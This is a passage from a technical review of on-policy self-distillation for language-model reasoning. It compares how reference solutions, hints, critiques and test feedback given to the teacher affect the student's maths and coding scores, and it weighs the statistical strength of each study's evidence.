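A solution to another problem contains no information about the answer to the present one. If it works as well as the correct solution, the answer can't have been necessary for a gain of that size. The original comparisons are therefore not evidence that the student learned from the reference. Two other results strengthen the case for elicitation. A single flawed algebra example also worked, and the untrained model already scored higher in its other mode. The training mostly seems to have made existing abilities easier to use, as with random rewards on Qwen models.

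The 1.7B student in Ichihara and colleagues' study fits this account particularly well. Its gains came from problems the untrained model already solved some of the time. On the 22 problems the untrained model had failed in all 48 attempts, the trained model gave only three correct answers in more than a thousand attempts. When trained with mismatched solutions, the 4B student did improve on problems it had never solved, giving about three correct answers per 48 attempts. But Ichihara and colleagues had tested the untrained model only in non-thinking mode, so it may already have been able to solve those problems in thinking mode.

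The correct solution may still contribute something. Two teachers can produce equally good students for different reasons, and seeing a correct solution may help in some ways and hurt in others, with the effects cancelling out. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, points out that seeing the solution changes the teacher's behaviour at every token, including those the student already had right. A teacher that has seen the solution may penalise a sound alternative, or a pause to check a result, because neither appears in the reference.

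*Purified OPSD* provides some evidence for such a hidden benefit. Qiu and Agarwal tested the method with teacher and student both in thinking mode, where a teacher without the solution starts with the same predictions as the student and so provides no training signal. After 100 steps, standard OPSD had lowered the three Qwen3 students' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified version had raised them by 0.7 to 1.9. These gains are small, but they didn't come from a difference in modes. Running the same method with a mismatched reference would show whether the gains came from the solution's content or just from having a worked solution in context.

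Not every text works, however. Physics solutions, the sum 1 + 1 and a bare final answer each left the 4B student worse than before. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) likewise finds that much of the improvement occurs without a reference, but that replacing genuine references with unrelated ones can reduce accuracy. Comparing right and wrong solutions can't show how much of a correct solution the teacher should see.

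The evidence for mismatched solutions is also narrow, since it comes from one model family and the clear wins are all in mathematics. Qwen3 models already have a trained thinking mode, so a non-thinking student has a lot to recover. The solution might matter much more for a model without such a mode, or on a task that the model fails however long it thinks, since training can't bring out an ability the model lacks.

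## Self-distillation with more or less of the solution

If students learn from the content of reference solutions, a teacher that sees more of a solution should usually train a better student. A dose-response design tests this by varying how much of the solution the teacher sees. The control is a teacher that sees only the problem, because even that teacher can improve a student.

Researchers have given the teacher less of the solution by shortening it, replacing it with a hint, or hiding parts of it. They have also given the teacher feedback on the student's attempt, which changes both how much the material reveals and how well it fits the attempt.

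### Six versions of each solution

AMPLE-MATH, the dataset in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, contains 5,319 mathematics problems with six versions of each solution. All six end in the same answer, so only the explanation varies. For 17 × 24, the gist version might be "split 24 into 20 and 4", the key-points version would list the two products and their sum, and the full trace would include every false start and check.

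The main experiment trained a student, Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,536 of the problems. A teacher in thinking mode scored short attempts that the student wrote in non-thinking mode. The student was then tested in thinking mode on 384 other problems, on which it had scored about 80 per cent before training. The table gives its gain after 100 steps.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Mean tokens | Training runs | Gain (points) |
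|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 4 | 2.41 |
| Gist of the method | 76 | 1 | 2.15 |
| Key points | 284 | 1 | 2.80 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the full trace | 841 | 1 | 2.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 4 | 2.38 |

A teacher with no reference produced 58 to 84 per cent of the gain from each of the six versions. The rank correlation between length and gain was only 0.14, so longer versions weren't reliably better. On the three competitions from the previous section, the full trace did worst. After 50 steps, students had gained an average of 4.1 points with no reference, 4.9 with the polished solution and 2.3 with the full trace.

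The polished solution's advantage over no reference was 1.30 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 2.41. This would count as significant if it were the only version tested. But with six versions, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one useless version would appear significant. The Holm correction therefore requires stronger evidence for the best of the six, and the polished solution didn't meet that standard.

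Two further controls suggest that the content has some effect. When the teacher saw a polished solution or key points taken from a different problem, the student scored about two points lower than with material from the right problem. Both differences remained significant after correction, though each came from a single pair of runs. Unrelated key points produced a smaller gain (0.65 points) than no reference, so misleading text probably caused part of the two-point difference.

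The clearest benefit came in a different model family. At step 50, SmolLM3-3B scored 2.0 points higher when trained with the full trace than when trained without a reference. By step 100, every version tested had left the model below its starting score, although the full trace lowered it the least. When SmolLM3 was tested answering directly instead of thinking first, the full trace's 2.0-point advantage at step 50 became a 10.6-point disadvantage.

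### Why longer attempts turned gains into losses

The same study then let the student think at length during training, with the same problems, references and test. At step 50, Qwen's gains had become losses whether the reference was the answer alone, the polished solution or the full trace. SmolLM3's gain with the full trace had also become a loss.

The most likely reason is that the change removed the difference in modes between teacher and student, and with it most of what the student had been learning. This fits the gains in the original setup, which were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62 per cent of the time when it could think first. With both in thinking mode, the student learns whatever the reference makes the teacher more likely to write, which need not be good reasoning.

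To see what the teacher preferred, the researchers compared its scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For an attempt $y$, let

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{p_T(y_t)}{p_S(y_t)}$$

be the average amount by which the teacher raises or lowers the student's tokens. A useful teacher should give right attempts a higher $\Delta$ than wrong ones. With the full trace, the teacher did so on short direct attempts, but on long thinking attempts the order reversed. Perhaps a long correct attempt contains detours and checks of its own, which look unlikely to a teacher that has just read a different finished argument. This can't be the whole explanation, since the differences between references were weaker in the first 1,024 tokens, the only part of a long attempt that counted in training.

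That limit is another possible cause, because it covers all of a direct attempt but only the opening of a long one. Extending it to 4,096 tokens, or spreading the scored text across the attempt, helped by less than one point when all the students were compared at step 25. The advantage had appeared to be about four points when the comparison student was trained to step 50 and the others only to step 25. The teacher also penalised words such as "wait" and "check", but it did this in both setups, and removing the penalty hardly changed how often the student used them. None of these tests fully isolates the cause, because the switch to thinking changed the mode, the length and the scored share of each attempt together.

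### Hints in place of solutions

A short extract from a solution still follows one derivation. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the derivation with more abstract hints. A large Qwen model read each solution and wrote a named strategy, a method-independent framing of the problem, and a category. It was instructed to leave out the final answer. For 17 × 24, the hints might be "use the distributive law", "rewrite a hard product as a combination of easy ones" and "arithmetic with whole numbers". They averaged 39, 25 and 18 tokens, versus 657 for the full solution.

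The table gives Avg@12 for Qwen3 students on the same three competitions. It averages each competition's best score among eight checkpoints.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
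| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

For the smallest student (1.7B), the category produced 96 per cent of the full solution's gain, and for the two larger ones it beat the full solution. In single runs, the best hint led the full solution by 1.4 points at 4B and 1.6 at 8B. Over three runs, the category's lead averaged only 1.0 point at 4B and 0.5 at 8B, and it was zero at 1.7B. Tian and colleagues didn't repeat the strategy condition, which had the highest score at 8B.

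They also checked whether the hints leaked answers. In an audit of 1,200 problems, no hint copied the answer, but 1.42 per cent of strategies, 0.33 per cent of framings and 0.08 per cent of categories gave it away in another form. When Qwen3-8B wrote the hints instead, these rates rose to 4.17, 2.58 and 0.17 per cent, and the best hints still beat the full solution at 4B and 8B. Leaked answers are therefore too rare to explain the results. However, the audit checked only for leaked answers, and naming a strategy can reveal the method, which is also task information.

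A category reveals very little of either, so its success suggests that training elicited abilities the student already had. But every trained student had a teacher with some kind of hint, so the comparison has no control without hints. Much of the gain in the table might have appeared without a hint, as it did with AMPLE-MATH.

Tian and colleagues also measured how far each kind of context moved the teacher's predictions away from the student's. The full solution moved them furthest at every model size, but it produced the best student only at 1.7B. Tian and colleagues suggest that a worked solution helps a model that can't reconstruct the procedure from a hint, but ties a more capable one to a single derivation. The experiment can't show whether this depends on the teacher or the student, because both were always the same size.

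Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, kept the steps of the solution but presented them differently. Another model rewrote each solution as a list of the starting facts, the goal, the constraints and a sequence of operations with their results, leaving out the final answer. On the same competitions, students whose teachers saw this guidance averaged 43.1, 64.3 and 65.4 at the three sizes, compared with 41.1, 61.7 and 63.6 for students whose teachers saw the full solution.

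Their controls are better evidence that content matters than most of the experiments with mismatched solutions. At 4B, guidance for a different problem gave a score of 61.8, the same as the untrained model's, and guidance with its steps out of order gave 62.2. Ichihara and colleagues' 4B student did improve with solutions to other problems, but they tested it in non-thinking mode, where it could improve much more by becoming more like a thinking model. A model that starts at 61.8 has little room to improve that way, so any remaining gain may depend more on the content.

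The size of the gain is doubtful, however, because these scores use the best checkpoint for each competition, chosen by its score on that same competition. When Zhao and colleagues instead selected one checkpoint per method by its average over all three competitions, the guidance no longer scored higher than the full solution at 4B. It scored 0.7 points higher at 8B and 0.7 points lower at 1.7B.

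They also found that when the teacher had seen the full solution, the trained student referred to a reference solution, answer key or hint in 2.2 per cent of its responses to new problems, although its prompts contained none of these. With the guidance, the rate was 0.4 per cent. The student evidently learns some things from a privileged teacher that make sense only to someone who can see the reference.

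### Partial and varied references

The most direct way to show the teacher less of a solution is to cut it short. In *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) always showed the teacher the final answer, along with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the reasoning before it. Their 1.7B student scored highest on AIME 2024 with half the reasoning, at 57.4 per cent compared with 57.2 for all of it. That difference is less than one correct answer out of the 360 answers in a single evaluation.

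The small average difference may hide opposite effects. The full reasoning worked best for easy problems, half of it for medium ones and only the answer for hard ones. Han and colleagues argue that reasoning far beyond the student's ability gives it targets it can't learn from. They therefore trained a small controller to choose the share of reasoning during training and rewarded it mainly for the student's later progress. This raised the score to 59.2, while choosing the share at random lowered it to 54.9. The controller set one share for all problems at a time, so its success doesn't confirm that hard problems need less of the solution.

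Differences of one or two points are hard to interpret in this field because the baseline varies by more than that. With full solutions, the 8B student's average across the three competitions is 63.6 in Zhao and colleagues' study, 64.8 in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* and 66.7 in Tian and colleagues' study, which used longer training. Han and colleagues took their baseline scores from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* instead of retraining those students.

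In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) attribute the weakness of full solutions to incidental features of the particular solution the teacher sees. When they kept the problem and the student's attempt fixed but swapped one valid solution for another, the teacher's next-token predictions could change sharply. To reduce this effect, they make four copies of the solution, hide a random 30 or 40 per cent of the tokens in each, and average the teacher's four sets of probabilities. This made the predictions less dependent on the choice of solution for 80 per cent of 500 problems.

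Averaging over several views raised the mean competition score of four models by 0.5 to 1.3 points compared with using the full solution. The number of views appears to matter more than hiding part of the solution. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 40.1 with the full solution, 40.3 with one partly hidden view and 41.2 with the average of four views. When 40 per cent of the tokens are hidden at random, about 97 per cent of the solution is visible in at least one of four views. The four views together therefore gave the teacher almost the same information as the full solution, and the gain, if it holds up, comes from how training combined that information.

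### Feedback that follows the student's attempt

Unlike a fixed reference solution, a critique can follow the student's own steps. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), the student, Qwen3-1.7B, solved hard mathematics problems in numbered steps. A frozen critic, QwQ-32B, compared each attempt with the reference solution and wrote a critique that repeated the student's steps up to the first error, replaced the faulty step and finished the problem in the student's notation. A copy of the student with thinking enabled then read the critique and scored the original attempt.

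| Training | Avg@12 | Majority vote of 12 | At least one of 12 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.6 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| Self-distillation, step-aligned critique | 35.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 |

Training with the critique beat GRPO by 16.1 points on Avg@12. Showing the teacher the reference solution was enough to get two-thirds of that lead. The remaining 5.3 points are the evidence that fitting the feedback to the attempt helps.

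Kara and Ersoy explain these points using each token's score, the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose the reference computes 17 × 24 as 17 × 25 − 17, while the student begins with 17 × 20. The student's step is correct, but the reference might lower the probability of "20" from 0.8 to 0.4, for a score of −0.69. A critique that repeats "17 × 20 = 340" and continues with "17 × 4 = 68" might instead raise the probability of "20" to 0.95, for a score of +0.17. It might also lower the probability of the student's incorrect "58" from 0.75 to 0.05, for a score of −2.71. The penalty then falls mainly on the error, as it would with process labels, although nobody has given the steps numerical labels.

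The teacher's scores depended heavily on the wording of the critique. When the critique quoted a faulty step before correcting it, the teacher tended to score the error favourably. When it called a step correct without repeating it, the teacher penalised the step anyway. Kara and Ersoy suspect that the teacher is largely copying, because language models tend to continue a repeated passage as it continued before. If so, the critique works partly as a template for the right text, and two critiques with the same verdict can have opposite effects. They illustrate this with the scores of individual attempts and don't compare students trained on the different wordings.

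The experiment doesn't separate the effects of fit and information. The critic had about 19 times as many parameters as the student, saw both the attempt and the reference, and was told to include the final answer. Its critique of a failed attempt therefore contained the location of the error and a complete corrected solution. A control could give the teacher a critique of a different attempt at the same problem, which would reveal almost as much about the task but fit the student's text less well. The study also didn't test a teacher without a reference, even though it paired a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student.

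The numbers are also imprecise. There were only 30 test problems, and Kara and Ersoy used those same problems to choose the best checkpoint for each method and each measure. With twelve answers per problem, the 5.3-point lead has a standard error of up to 3.5 points from random sampling alone. The lead over GRPO is much larger than this error, but by the end of training the two self-distilled students were only about 8 points ahead of GRPO.

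Qiu and Agarwal got a less favourable result when they trained 4B and 8B students to imitate verified corrections of the students' own errors. The students learned to predict the corrections, but they repaired errors less often than students trained with standard OPSD. When imitation replaced OPSD entirely, the average score over five competitions fell below the untrained model's by 7.3 points at 4B and 2.4 points at 8B. The repair test used only 20 to 25 questions, on which the untrained models already scored around 90 per cent. Imitation is also a different mechanism from scoring the student's text. Even so, tailoring corrections to the students' errors did not guarantee improvement.

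Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* that when the teacher scores the student's text, feedback can affect the scores only while the attempt is still compatible with it. Once the student has written "17 × 4 = 58" and gone on to add 340 and 58, feedback about the second product has little bearing on the tokens that follow. Their method therefore also trains on new responses that the teacher writes after seeing the feedback. On knowledge and agent tasks, it beat standard distillation from feedback.

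### Error messages, past successes and the attempt itself

Programming tasks provide feedback without a stronger critic, because a computer can run the student's code. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. Their teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, received error messages and failed tests. If another of the student's attempts at the same problem had passed, the teacher received that program too. The student solved 27.9 per cent of the problems before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after self-distillation.

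Shorter runs compared the kinds of feedback. The middle column gives the teacher's accuracy at writing a program with the feedback before training.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Teacher (%) | Trained student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful program by the student | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

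A successful program written by the student adds almost no outside information beyond the mark showing that it succeeded, and GRPO also uses such marks. With just that program, self-distillation scored only slightly above GRPO. Adding the test output raised the student's score by 5.7 points, so most of the advantage over GRPO depended on extra information about what had gone wrong. The test output hardly changed how well the teacher solved problems, so the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it teaches.

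Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's context lowered the student's score by 3.8 points, even though this context was the longest. The teacher repeated the failure much more often, producing the same test output as the original attempt 30 per cent of the time instead of 10. This supports Kara and Ersoy's suspicion about copying. Fitting feedback to an attempt evidently doesn't mean showing the teacher the whole attempt.

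To separate the content of the feedback from its precision, Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the teacher's token scores into one number per response, so that the student received no more detail about where it had erred than under GRPO. The student still did better than under GRPO, and scoring each token separately helped further. In another comparison, imitating the teacher's successful programs gave 42.7 per cent, about six points less than having a teacher score the student's own programs.

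The benefit depended on how well the model could use the information it was given. Self-distillation performed far better than GRPO on larger Qwen3 models, only slightly better on small ones, and worse on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

### When extra information reaches the student

Seeing the solution also helps a teacher recover from a student's mistake. Qiu and Agarwal cut off students' attempts just after a verified error and had the teacher continue. The 4B teacher recovered 66.0 per cent of the time with only the problem, 88.5 per cent with the solution and 51.0 per cent with a solution to another problem. But OPSD gives the student only the teacher's scores for the student's own tokens, not these continuations, and the solution did little to improve those scores. In most settings, the teacher disagreed with right attempts about as much as with wrong ones, with or without the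 solution.

In self-distillation, giving the teacher more information doesn't reliably help the student learn more. It is most likely to help when the teacher couldn't otherwise tell what was wrong, as with the test output of a failed program. It may also help the smallest models. The full solution was the best context for Tian and colleagues' 1.7B student but not for their larger ones. In Qiu and Agarwal's study, a teacher with the solution was better than the student at choosing among possible next steps only at 1.7B, where its choices succeeded 5.7 points more often.

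How well the feedback fits the student's attempt should matter more when the teacher can already solve the problem and the student is partly right but using its own approach. A full solution then adds little the teacher needs, and it can lead the teacher to give correct steps low scores. If nothing in the attempt is worth keeping, the critic has to write out a whole solution. In Kara and Ersoy's example of this, the critique produced much the same scores as the reference solution.
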